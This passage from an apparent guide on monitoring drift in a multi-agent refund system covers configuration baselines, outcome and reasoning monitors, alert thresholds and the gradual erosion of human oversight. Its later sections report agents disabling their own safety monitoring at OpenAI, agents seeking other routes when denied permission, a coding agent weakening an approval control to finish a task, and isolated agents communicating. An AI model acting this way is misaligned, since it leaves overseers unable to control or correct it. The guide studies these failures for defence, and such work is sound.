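To control memory, the shop can treat facts and rules differently. Agents may save facts about a single case, such as "customer sent a photo of the crack", and software deletes them after, say, 90 days. Agents can only propose general rules and edits to skill files, and these proposals go through the same review and tests as an engineer's prompt edit. The approved skill files are read-only, so an agent can't skip this step. Some notes are hard to classify. "This customer's claims are always genuine" is about one person but would affect how agents handle all of that customer's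 later claims, so the shop should treat it as a rule.

The main drawback of reviewing proposed rules is the staff time it takes. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and one in 100 produces a proposed rule, staff have 100 to read every day, which takes more than three hours at two minutes each. They will probably start approving rules without much thought, so it would be better to group similar proposals and review them once a week. Weekly review makes the agents learn more slowly, and they also lose useful facts when notes expire.

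Notes can also become wrong because something else has improved. Suppose the courier's tool has always reported delivery dates two days too early, and the orchestrator has stored a note to add two days before checking the 30-day return window. The courier then corrects the dates. The orchestrator keeps adding two days, so the shop starts accepting returns that are up to two days late. Probing the tool would reveal the correction, but a reviewer who looked only at the tool would rightly approve it. Before approving any change to a tool or model, the reviewer should therefore search the agents' memory for notes about it.

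## Finding drift in the running system

Model updates, tool edits and agents' notes can reach the refund desk without a change request, so staff have to look for drift in the running system. They need two kinds of detector. One compares the live configuration with the approved baseline, and would find intake's unused payment permission. The other compares the agents' behaviour with a recorded reference, and could reveal a serving fault at the model provider.

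A team with only one kind of detector may notice a change but be unable to explain it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked a deployed agent's performance over successive batches of work. Engineers had logged a release in three of the gaps between batches. Excluding those gaps hardly altered the estimated rate of change in performance, so most of the change happened when no release was logged. Performance changed in a few jumps rather than steadily. The paper suggests that someone may have changed a setting, or a prompt stored outside the code repository. Comparing the live configuration with a baseline could have confirmed this or ruled it out.

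### Reading, comparing and restoring

The configuration check repeatedly reads the live state and compares it with the baseline. If they differ, it restores the approved state or alerts a person. It has to read the live state from the running agents and from the services that enforce their limits, because a configuration file shows only what somebody meant to deploy.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes such a cycle for banks. A scanner collects each agent's model version, tools, prompt hash and declared dependencies on a schedule and after every edit to the agent's configuration file. Another check compares the hash of the prompt in use with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. The paper recommends checking the riskiest agents' prompts at every call and the others' daily or weekly. With a daily check, the refund desk could run 10,000 cases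 on an unapproved prompt. Hashing a prompt takes almost no compute, so the shop should check at every call.

Some differences will turn out to be approved changes that somebody forgot to add to the baseline. To tell these from unapproved changes, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends keeping an approval record for every change to a system prompt or sampling setting. It also recommends tracking version changes in outside software and in the servers that host the model.

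A difference may also come from a faulty reading. If the settings service times out and returns an empty list, software that treats the list as a valid answer will report that the payment agent has lost all its permissions. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with two agents that check cloud systems against their declared state. They must try at least two different tools before reaching a conclusion about any property. On a set of fault-finding tasks in which one tool silently returned nothing, RIVA got 50.0 percent right, compared with 27.3 percent for an ordinary single agent. With every tool working, the scores were 43.8 and 28.0 percent. A broken tool should not improve RIVA's score, so the exact figures deserve little weight. All of them are also too low to justify letting a language model decide what to restore. But ordinary software can apply the same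 principle by reading a permission in two ways before acting on it.

Automatically restoring the baseline is riskier for an agent than for a server with an extra program. Abuzakuk and colleagues list emergency fixes among the causes of drift, and software must not undo these. Suppose customers discover that they can get refunds for orders they never placed, and the on-call engineer cuts the payment agent's limit to zero. Five minutes later, the restoration software detects a difference from the baseline and resets the limit to $200. A sensible rule is to let the software reduce an agent's authority without approval but never restore it.

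| Difference from the baseline | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has an extra permission | Remove it automatically and tell the owner | Restoring the baseline reduces what the agent can do |
| An agent lacks an approved permission | Ask a person | Somebody may have removed it to stop harm |
| A prompt differs | Suspend the agent and ask a person | Other parts may have changed with it, so restoring the prompt alone could create an untested mixture |
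| The approved model is no longer available | Stop new cases and ask a person | The approved state no longer exists |
| The same difference returns after a restoration | Stop restoring and ask a person | Another program or person is changing it back |

Removing a permission can still leave a case half finished, for example when an agent has booked a courier but not yet paid the customer, so interrupted cases should go to staff. Every emergency change also needs a short record with an expiry time. The comparison can then accept the change until that time, say noon the next day, when somebody has to approve it properly or reverse it.

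### The links that agents really use

The list of links can match the baseline exactly and still be wrong about which agents communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

The operator therefore needs a second map, drawn from observed traffic. *Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, 2026), a draft technical standard, proposes collecting data at network gateways and inside the agents. An agent's own log can show which task a message belonged to, but it may miss anything that bypasses the logging code. A gateway records whatever passes through it, but misses messages between agents on the same machine. AgentSight (2025), which Ge and colleagues describe, covers some of that gap by recording model traffic and operating-system events together.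 It matches them by time and process, so some of the links it reports are inferences.

At the refund desk, one day's comparison might look like this:

| Link | Declared? | Cases using it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to intake | Yes | 10,000 | None |
| Orchestrator to fraud check | Yes | 9,400 | Find out why 600 cases skipped the check |
| Intake to payment | No | 3 | Block the link and investigate at once |
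| Fraud check reads intake's notes in shared memory | No | 210 | Restrict the memory, or declare the link and test it |

The second row would be easy to miss, because software that looks only for forbidden links wouldn't detect it. The fourth appears only if every note names the agent that wrote it. A map can't include channels that nobody thought to observe, so the network should refuse every connection that the baseline doesn't list.

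Agents can also use approved links in an unexpected order. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared the declared workflow of several agents with the steps that each run actually took. Runs that deviated failed 2.1 times as often as runs that followed the workflow. This is only a correlation, and as Guo and colleagues point out, an agent may be right to deviate when a tool returns something unexpected. An unusual order is therefore a reason to read the transcript, not to block the message as one would for an undeclared link.

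### The same requests, different outcomes

The simplest behavioural check is to run a fixed set of requests regularly and count how many outcomes change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper with no experiments, define the statistic as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of requests the system receives, which the operator estimates from the test set. Abbas and colleagues compare each version with the next, but to find drift the shop should compare today's system with the approved baseline. Otherwise, a slow change could look harmless in each weekly comparison.

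Suppose the shop runs 1,000 past requests through a copy of the live system, with the payment tool connected to a test account:

| Outcome under the baseline | Now: pay | Now: refuse | Now: hold for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (690) | 668 | 16 | 6 |
| Refuse (250) | 21 | 227 | 2 |
| Hold for a human (60) | 5 | 0 | 55 |

The outcome changed for 16 + 6 + 21 + 2 + 5 = 50 requests, so $D$ is 5 percent. Most of these changes cancel out in the totals. Payments rise only from 690 to 694, and refusals fall from 250 to 243.

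Some of the 50 changes are due to chance. If an unchanged system gives a request its usual outcome with probability $p$ and one other outcome the rest of the time, two runs will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. With $p$ at 98 percent, that is 3.9 percent, or about 39 of the 1,000 requests. An unchanged system would produce 50 or more disagreements about one time in twenty, so the total is weak evidence of drift.

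Five of the 60 large refunds no longer stop for human approval. This is much stronger evidence of drift if the approved baseline held all 60 in every repeated run. With 600 large refunds a day, the same rate would let about 50 through without approval. Staff should therefore start with the most harmful kind of change.

A nonzero $D$ doesn't prove that anything got worse, since some of the 21 new payments may correct old mistakes. The statistic also misses changes within an outcome. If the system used to refund $40 and now refunds $140, both count as "pay". Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well. The refund desk could also record the amount and the card as part of the outcome.

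The copy has to include today's memory and call the real read-only tools, or the test will miss changes in whatever it leaves out. At 20 cents a request, running the full set costs $200. Running a different fifth each day costs $40 a day and covers every request within five days.

A fixed set can't show that customers have started to write different complaints, so the shop also has to watch live measures such as the approval rate, the average refund and the share of cases that stop for a human. A good result in one measure can be a warning when combined with another. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests an alert when user satisfaction is high while more requests get past the safety filters. The refund desk could watch for satisfaction and undeserved refunds rising together.

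### Monitoring how agents reason

An agent can keep choosing the same outcomes for different reasons. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a credit agent that still approves 73 percent of applications but has changed its grounds for doing so, which could leave it open to manipulation later. Their monitor compares the reasoning text that an agent writes before it acts with a reference they call the "Golden Path":

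1. Collect reasoning from approved test runs, at least 500 for the riskiest agents. People read at least a tenth of these and confirm that the reasoning is acceptable.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The average of these vectors, $\mathbf{g}$, is the reference.
3. In live use, average the vectors from the agent's most recent runs, 100 in the paper's simulation, to get $\mathbf{p}$.
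4. Calculate the distance between the two averages:

$$D_t = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

This $D_t$ is a distance between texts, unrelated to the share of changed outcomes in RADE. It is 0 when the averages point in the same direction and can rise to 2. To set the alert threshold $\delta$, software draws one sample of 500 and one of 100 from the approved texts and measures the distance between their averages, repeating this 1,000 times. It then sets $\delta$ so that only 5 percent of these distances exceed it. The sample sizes must match those in live use because an average of 100 texts varies more than an average of 500. When Narayanan and Nagaraj instead split the 500 texts into two equal halves, the threshold was so low that about 90 percent of unchanged high-risk agents were flagged.

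In the simulation, the threshold $\delta$ was about 0.021 for the riskiest agents. A distance between 0.021 and 0.0315 ($1.5\delta$) raises a soft flag, and a person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while it keeps working. A larger distance, or a soft flag that nobody resolves within two days, raises a hard flag and suspends the agent. Every agent that depends on the suspended one also stops. At the refund desk, where all the workers exchange messages with the orchestrator, suspending one worker could stop the whole system.

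A model update makes the reference invalid, because a new model may phrase the same reasoning differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj require the agent to stop immediately and the software to discard the old reference and recent data. The agent returns only after it has passed its tests and has a new reference. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two higher risk categories.

This rule is sound for an update that arrives without warning, but at the refund desk one update would suspend all five agents because they share a main model. If all five counted as high-risk, people would have to read 250 reasoning texts before the desk reopened, which takes more than 12 hours at three minutes each. With a pinned model, the shop can prepare the new reference in a shadow run while the approved version continues to handle customers. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software detects updates by checking the provider's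 version information, so a serving fault that leaves the version unchanged would not trigger the rule.

They tested the monitor on 17 simulated agents, using random vectors instead of text from language models. It passed all ten unchanged agents and gave a hard flag to all seven altered ones. The alteration was large, putting the distances at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the test provides little evidence about subtle drift. The absence of false alarms was partly luck, because the false-alarm rates they had chosen gave only about a 55 percent chance that all ten unchanged agents would pass without a flag.

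Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Averaging also hides rare problems, because one dangerous transcript among 100 barely changes the average. The monitor is best for choosing which transcripts people should read.

### Evidence from simulations and pilots

Rath's *Agent Drift* reports the most dramatic figures on behavioural drift. Across 847 simulated workflows, stable systems succeeded 87.3 percent of the time and drifted ones 50.6 percent, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath measured drift with an index of twelve components, including output similarity, tool choice, agreement between agents and how often people intervene. An alert follows when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive 50-interaction windows.

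A simulation like this can show that software can calculate the index and that the index responds to the kinds of drift simulated. It can also suggest what to look for in a live system. It can't show how quickly real agents drift or whether 0.75 is a good threshold, because the results depend on how Rath modeled the agents. Part of the reported damage also follows from the definition of drift. Rath classes systems as drifted when their index is low, and more human intervention lowers the index, so drifted systems would be expected to need more intervention.

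The index could also miss serious faults. The three measures of tool use make up a quarter of it, so if all three fell from 1 to 0 while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be 0.75. That would not trigger an alert, because the index must fall below 0.75. A separate threshold for each measure would be better.

The evidence for AgentEval is better because engineers used it in their work. It uses a language model to score each step of a run and compares versions. During a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, it raised 23 alerts. The teams judged eight to be genuine regressions, 12 borderline and three false alarms, so between 35 and 87 percent of the alerts were useful, depending on whether the borderline cases count. In one genuine case, a looser prompt template made a customer-service agent worse at filling in the details for account lookups, and the team reversed the change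 within hours.

Chance may explain many of the borderline alerts. If each of the pilot's 342 evaluation runs made a single comparison at the 5 percent level, about 17 would have looked significant even if nothing had changed, though AgentEval's second threshold should have removed some of these. Nobody counted the regressions AgentEval missed. The pilot also tested versions before release, so it gives little evidence about drift in a live system. Its workflows were mostly sequential, and Guo and colleagues expect the method to work less well when agents hand work to one another in parallel without declaring the dependencies.

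Langay's NEXUS (2026) collected live data for roughly ten weeks, recording events before and after each step its agents took. But as Ge and colleagues point out, the test on real records covered only 15 production tasks, and no labels showed which of them had drifted. The project showed that the logging worked, but nobody can calculate how much of the drift the detector found or how often it was wrong. Even with labels, 15 tasks would have been too few, because a detector that classified all of them correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 18 percent.

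### Setting thresholds

False alarms add up across detectors, as they do across test categories. Suppose the refund desk has twenty detectors, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any day. If they err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The shop can expect about one false alarm every five days, or 12 in two months. If real drift happens once in those two months and the detectors have an 80 percent chance of catching it, about one alert in 16 will be genuine. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms will probably check the next alert less carefully.

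| Rule for each of the 20 detectors | Chance of a false alarm on a given day | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at the 1% level | 18% | 5 days |
| Alert at the 0.05% level | 1% | 100 days |
| Alert at the 1% level on two days running | 0.2% | 500 days |

Stricter rules miss more real drift or find it later. Suppose the daily approval rate averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation of one point. The upper threshold is then about 72.3 percent at the 1 percent level and about 73.3 percent at the 0.05 percent level. If drift raises the average to 73 percent, the first threshold triggers an alert on about 75 percent of days and the second on only 39 percent. A rule that waits for a second day lets the system decide another 10,000 cases before anyone investigates. The 500-day figure is also too optimistic, because a busy Christmas can distort the same measure for two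 weeks. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays, and each December with earlier Decembers, removes some of this variation.

Not every detector needs a statistical threshold. An extra permission or an undeclared link is either there or not, so one confirmed case should be enough for an alert. For the other detectors, the shop can set thresholds as follows:

1. Decide how many false alarms staff can investigate properly, such as one a month, and divide that allowance among the detectors. Give the largest share to those that watch for the worst harm.
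2. Run the detectors on the approved system without sending alerts. A silent month proves little, since a detector with no false alarms in 30 days could still have a true daily rate of nearly 10 percent. Resampling many past cases, as Narayanan and Nagaraj do, gives a better estimate.
3. Plant faults of different sizes in a test copy and record which ones each detector finds. If it misses a fault that would matter, collect more cases or choose a better measure.
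4. Set a lower threshold for asking a person to look and a higher one for stopping an agent.
5. Repeat these steps after each release that changes normal behaviour.

The allowance for false flags has to be set per day, not per test. Narayanan and Nagaraj's 5 percent rate applies to each window. An agent that handles 10,000 cases a day fills 100 separate windows of 100 cases, so it would raise about five false soft flags daily.

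AgentEval raises an alert only if a change is statistically significant and also more than two standard deviations from the historical average. With enough cases, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the second condition filters out changes within the system's usual range.

Default settings from another company's system may not transfer. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents, comes with 60 reference examples for engineering work in Chinese and English. Its notes from practical use recommend adjusting these examples for each field and removing automatic notifications from the input, since a detector could mistake them for user messages. To improve the alert threshold over time, people label the alerts closest to it, where labels should be most informative. This method is plausible, but the paper tested it only on synthetic alerts.

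### The first hour after a real alert

The refund desk receives about 420 requests an hour, and about 290 of them normally lead to a payment. Delaying those payments for an hour does little harm compared with sending money to the wrong people, so staff can delay them before they know the cause.

1. In the first five minutes, hold every action that nobody can reverse. The payment tool queues refunds while the other agents continue. Then confirm the alert with a second reading. Don't rely on the agents' own confidence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a disaster-response scenario in which an agent misjudges damage in drone images while its confidence scores stay high.
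2. By minute 15, save the live configuration, the agents' memory and the recent transcripts. Restoring the baseline first could overwrite the evidence of what changed.
3. By minute 30, combine the detectors' results to narrow down the cause, using the table below. Check the agents that supply the faulty one as well. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 63 percent of failures in individual steps came from an error further upstream.
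4. By minute 45, decide who will handle new cases. The choices are the last known-good baseline, a backup agent or people. A backup that uses the same model won't help if the model is the problem.
5. By the end of the hour, mark the affected cases and put them in a queue for human review, as *Agent-Native Applications* recommends. Name one person to lead the investigation, and tell the people who approve large refunds that recent risk ratings may be wrong.

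| Live configuration | Fixed requests | Live results | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from baseline | Outcomes changed | Changed | The item that differs |
| Differs from baseline | Same outcomes | Same | An unused permission or link, which still has to go |
| Matches baseline | Outcomes changed | Changed | The provider's servers, remote tools or the agents' memory |
| Matches baseline | Same outcomes | Changed | New kinds of request, or a real event such as a faulty batch of kettles |

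The affected period starts at the last check the system passed, rather than at the alert. About 420 decisions need review if an hourly check raised the alert, but there may be 10,000 if a daily test did, and these would take 500 hours to read at three minutes each. Staff should start with the cases where the changed part caused a payment or may have caused an honest customer to lose a refund. A random sample of perhaps 300 of the remaining cases can then show whether staff need to read them all.

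## How unreviewed changes add up to weaker human oversight

The people on duty can respond well in the first hour after an alert only if they understand the system and have time to look at it. Ordinary changes to the refund desk can gradually take away both. Most of these changes shorten a queue or simplify a screen and don't look like changes to oversight, so they may never reach the strictest review tier. Each one also weakens oversight too little for anyone to notice.

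### How supervision weakens

Approval thresholds tend to rise. With a $200 limit, about 600 refunds a day wait for human approval. The queue grows with prices and order volumes, and raising the limit by a tenth is an easy way to shorten it. Six such increases bring the limit to $200 × 1.1⁶, or $354. The refund for the $350 order, which once escaped review because a faulty prompt split it in two, would then escape review without being split. Staff feel less pressure to lower the limit, because they deal with a long queue every day but may never discover a wrongly approved refund.

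Permissions can outlast the tasks they were granted for. Suppose the bank's systems fail one afternoon, and an engineer lets the payment agent issue store credit without approval. The bank recovers that evening, but removing the permission wouldn't make anyone's work easier, so it stays. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, found that in 28 of the 44 cases in one category, agents used access from an earlier task for activities beyond its original scope. Someone had granted that access, so a check only for whether the agent has permission would allow the action.

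A monitor may not cover agents added after it was set up. The refund desk's monitor reads the transcripts of five agents because the desk had only five at the time. If nobody updates it when the translation agent becomes permanent, it will receive the English text but not the customer's original message. If the agent then mistranslates "I haven't sent it back yet" as "I've sent it back", every later step will look correct.

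Temporary sub-agents create a similar gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces a user's request. A monitor with access only to the sub-agent's conversation may therefore classify the task as authorised even if no user asked for it. Anthropic also checks each task when it is delegated, while the original request is still visible.

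Summaries replace the records that reviewers used to read. Suppose an approver who used to see the customer's message and the refund clause now sees a two-line summary written by an agent. This might save two minutes per case, but if the agent has misread the case, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this with summaries that look harmless.

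Showing people the raw record isn't always better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. The prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. An approver at the refund desk needs to see how much money would go to which card, as well as the evidence for the refund.

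Reviewers also start to approve by habit. If 594 of the day's 600 large refunds are fine, someone who clicks "approve" every time is right 99 percent of the time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited supply and each request as using some of it. In its opening example, a reviewer who has already approved hundreds of routine actions approves a malicious one too, while a reviewer who gets only five requests reads each carefully.

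These problems make one another worse. As the queue grows, reviewers want summaries. Summaries make approval faster and less careful, and the resulting 99 percent approval rate looks like a good reason to raise the threshold for review.

### Six changes within tolerance

Suppose the shop tests its first approved baseline with planted harmful actions, and people stop 72 percent of them, at the approval point or after an alert from the monitor. Because test results vary, the release rules allow the share stopped to be up to a tenth lower with each new version than with the one before. Over the next year the shop makes six changes, and each lowers the share by the full tenth.

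| Change | Harmful actions stopped | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First approved baseline | 72.0% | 280 |
| Approval threshold rises to $220 | 64.8% | 352 |
| Store-credit permission stays after the bank's outage | 58.3% | 417 |
| Translator joins, but the monitor doesn't read its work | 52.5% | 475 |
| Approvers see a summary instead of the customer's message | 47.2% | 528 |
| Monitor flags fewer cases, to reduce false alarms | 42.5% | 575 |
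| A growing queue halves the time spent on each approval | 38.3% | 617 |

The calculation is

$$0.72 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.38$$

Every version passed its comparison with the one before, yet people now stop only 38 percent of harmful actions, and more than twice as many get through as at the original baseline. If the shop had applied the same tolerance to that baseline, the second change would have failed, because it left people stopping 58.3 percent of harmful actions, 19 percent below the original 72 percent. Oversight therefore has to be measured against the original approved baseline as well as the previous version.

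Comparing each release with the original baseline also takes far fewer test cases than comparing it with the previous release. Under the earlier formula for comparing two versions, with the same error rates, detecting the first fall, from 72 to 64.8 percent, takes about 710 planted cases per version, while detecting the whole fall, from 72 to 38 percent, takes about 33. A team that planted 100 cases per release would miss any single step at least 70 percent of the time but would almost certainly detect the whole fall by comparing with the baseline.

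The 38 percent figure is based on the assumption that each change removes a tenth of the remaining protection. The total loss is smaller if two changes hide the same cases. It is larger if one safeguard was making up for another. For example, approvers may take less care because they expect the monitor to catch their mistakes, while the monitor's owner reduces its alerts because people check the large refunds anyway. The shop can't work out the combined effect from six separate tests, so it has to measure the running system as a whole.

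### Explanations from accidents in other industries

Researchers who study accidents have described this kind of gradual loss for decades. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" from NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had openly recorded erosion of the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, whereas previously others had to prove it was safe. The managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and nobody had to break a rule knowingly because the standard had changed. An approver at the refund desk who faithfully applies a $354 limit is likewise following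 a standard that has changed.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook calls the cause "practical drift", in which what each group does slowly moves away from the written procedures. Each group adapts the rules sensibly to its own work, and nothing goes wrong until the groups suddenly depend on one another and each assumes the others still follow the original rules. In Iraq, the helicopters and the fighters used different radio frequencies. Similarly, the fraud team at the refund desk might start using "medium risk" to mean "read this carefully" while the approvers have learned that medium-risk refunds are usually fine.

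In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organization as working inside three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff, or has accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overload, and both efforts tend to move the work towards accidents. Rasmussen also pointed out that if a system has several layers of protection, breaking one has no visible effect while the others hold. The layers can therefore weaken one after another without warning.

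Barkett and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which is probably the closest parallel to change management. During development, Boeing expanded the authority of MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down, and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable. One plane crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after faulty sensor data repeatedly triggered the software.

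All of these accounts start from an accident and work backwards, so they can't show how often similar drift ends harmlessly. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this about their own cases. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They apply the theory to AI companies by analogy, pointing to commercial pressure and to companies that design and run the tests of their own models, but they don't measure whether any company's safety standard has changed.

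### How people loosen control of agents

Most of the direct evidence comes from people who supervise coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it.

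Some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who they are. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using Claude Code several times a day. These people may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also required approval by default, so users could only move toward giving it more autonomy.

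Standing permissions are spreading too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with the word "python", although a Python program can do nearly anything the user's computer can.

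Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how well people review permission prompts. In each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, but did not run the command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after at least 50 prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

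Anthropic published these figures to support a new product default. The testers had less to lose because they were working in a practice environment, not on their own code. The drop from 17 to 5 percent may also partly reflect that testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of controlling an agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. Participants who approved actions one at a time refused about 60 percent of the excessive actions they saw in prompts. In the first sample of 94 people, those who wrote standing rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the plausible range for the difference was 10 to 40 points. The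 result still suggests that people find it hard to write general rules that anticipate what they would refuse in a particular case.

Poor user review also contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents of real damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in 80 of those 105 the user had switched on automatic approval. These counts can't establish a failure rate for automatic approval, because nobody reports the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

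There is fairly good evidence that individual reviewers become less careful, but none of these studies followed a multi-agent system through successive releases and measured how much harm its supervisors stopped. So the claim that whole organizations lose control of their agents, as NASA lost control of its launch standard, rests mainly on analogy.

### When looser control is an improvement

Anthropic interprets experienced users' behaviour more favourably, suggesting that they stop checking every step once they have learned what the agent does well, and step in when something goes wrong. These users approve fewer individual actions, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from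 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they are willing to disagree when the question is worth their time. The high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe.

The interruption figures are limited evidence. In Anthropic's classification, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing information or a correction (32 percent), followed by slow or excessive work (17 percent). Preventing harm isn't among the listed reasons. Anthropic also treats both more interruptions by customers and fewer interventions by staff as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each count as good, the figures can't be used to tell justified trust from fading attention.

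*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, describes people who became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. Giving people more information didn't always help, because some participants gave up reading it.

People also need enough time to step in. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test before release. But the refund desk sends money within minutes, so a person who is only watching may not notice a mistake until the customer has the money.

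Even so, a higher approval threshold can be safer. Suppose 20 harmful refunds above $200 arrive each day, 12 of them above $400. If tired approvers stop 40 percent of those above $200, they catch 8. If raising the threshold to $400 gives them time to stop 90 percent of those above $400, they catch about 11. Since the direction of a change doesn't show whether oversight has improved, the shop has to measure how many harmful actions people stop.

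### Changes that agents write

Besides adding to reviewers' workload, a coding agent may weaken a control because it is in the way of a task. If an engineer asks an agent to reduce complaints about slow refunds, the agent could do so by raising the approval threshold to $1,000. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when denied permission, and that an agent can stay within its permissions while going beyond its task.

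In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents doing routine work had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company announced two main controls in response.

The first is an update to Auto-review, a separate agent that approves or rejects certain actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI requires Auto-review for all internal Codex use. It was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that Auto-review now also has specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring and to make sure monitoring is applied correctly.

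The second control is still a plan. OpenAI wants every category of workload (the jobs that agents or people start on its computers) to have a valid "safety case" that specifies the monitoring it needs. Software would stop any workload that had no valid case or failed to meet its requirements. The plan addresses a gap like the one at the refund desk, since some monitored agents had started workloads that had no monitoring of their own. The company gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

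OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence. The company says it is "building towards" such cases and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If the standard for accepting a case is weak, a rule that every workload needs one will therefore be weak too.

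Auto-review is further along. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so a person had to step in for only three actions, compared with 720 under manual approval. In artificial tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3 percent of actions in which an overeager agent went too far.

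These results date from April, so they don't cover the October instructions. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer. An automated reviewer can save people from making hundreds of dull decisions, but it needs a hard limit as a backup.

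According to EconoTimes, monitoring for Codex runs in the service that handles requests to the model, outside the agent's direct control. The refund desk could do the same by running its monitor under an account that coding agents can read but not change. The agents could still propose edits to approval points and monitors, but only a named person could apply them. The software that starts new agents should attach the monitor itself and block any agent without one from starting.

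### Remedies and what they cost

The most important remedy is to give real authority to the outside reviewer whom the strictest review tier already requires for changes to approval points and monitors. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, distinguish between carrying out a change and having the authority to accept its remaining risk. In their scheme, several approvals count as one if the same manager can overrule them all, and a safety authority is independent if nobody can normally waive its refusal. The scheme is theoretical and they haven't tested it, but the shop can use it to check its own approvals. For example, the shop has only one approver if the head of customer service can overrule the person who controls the $200 threshold.

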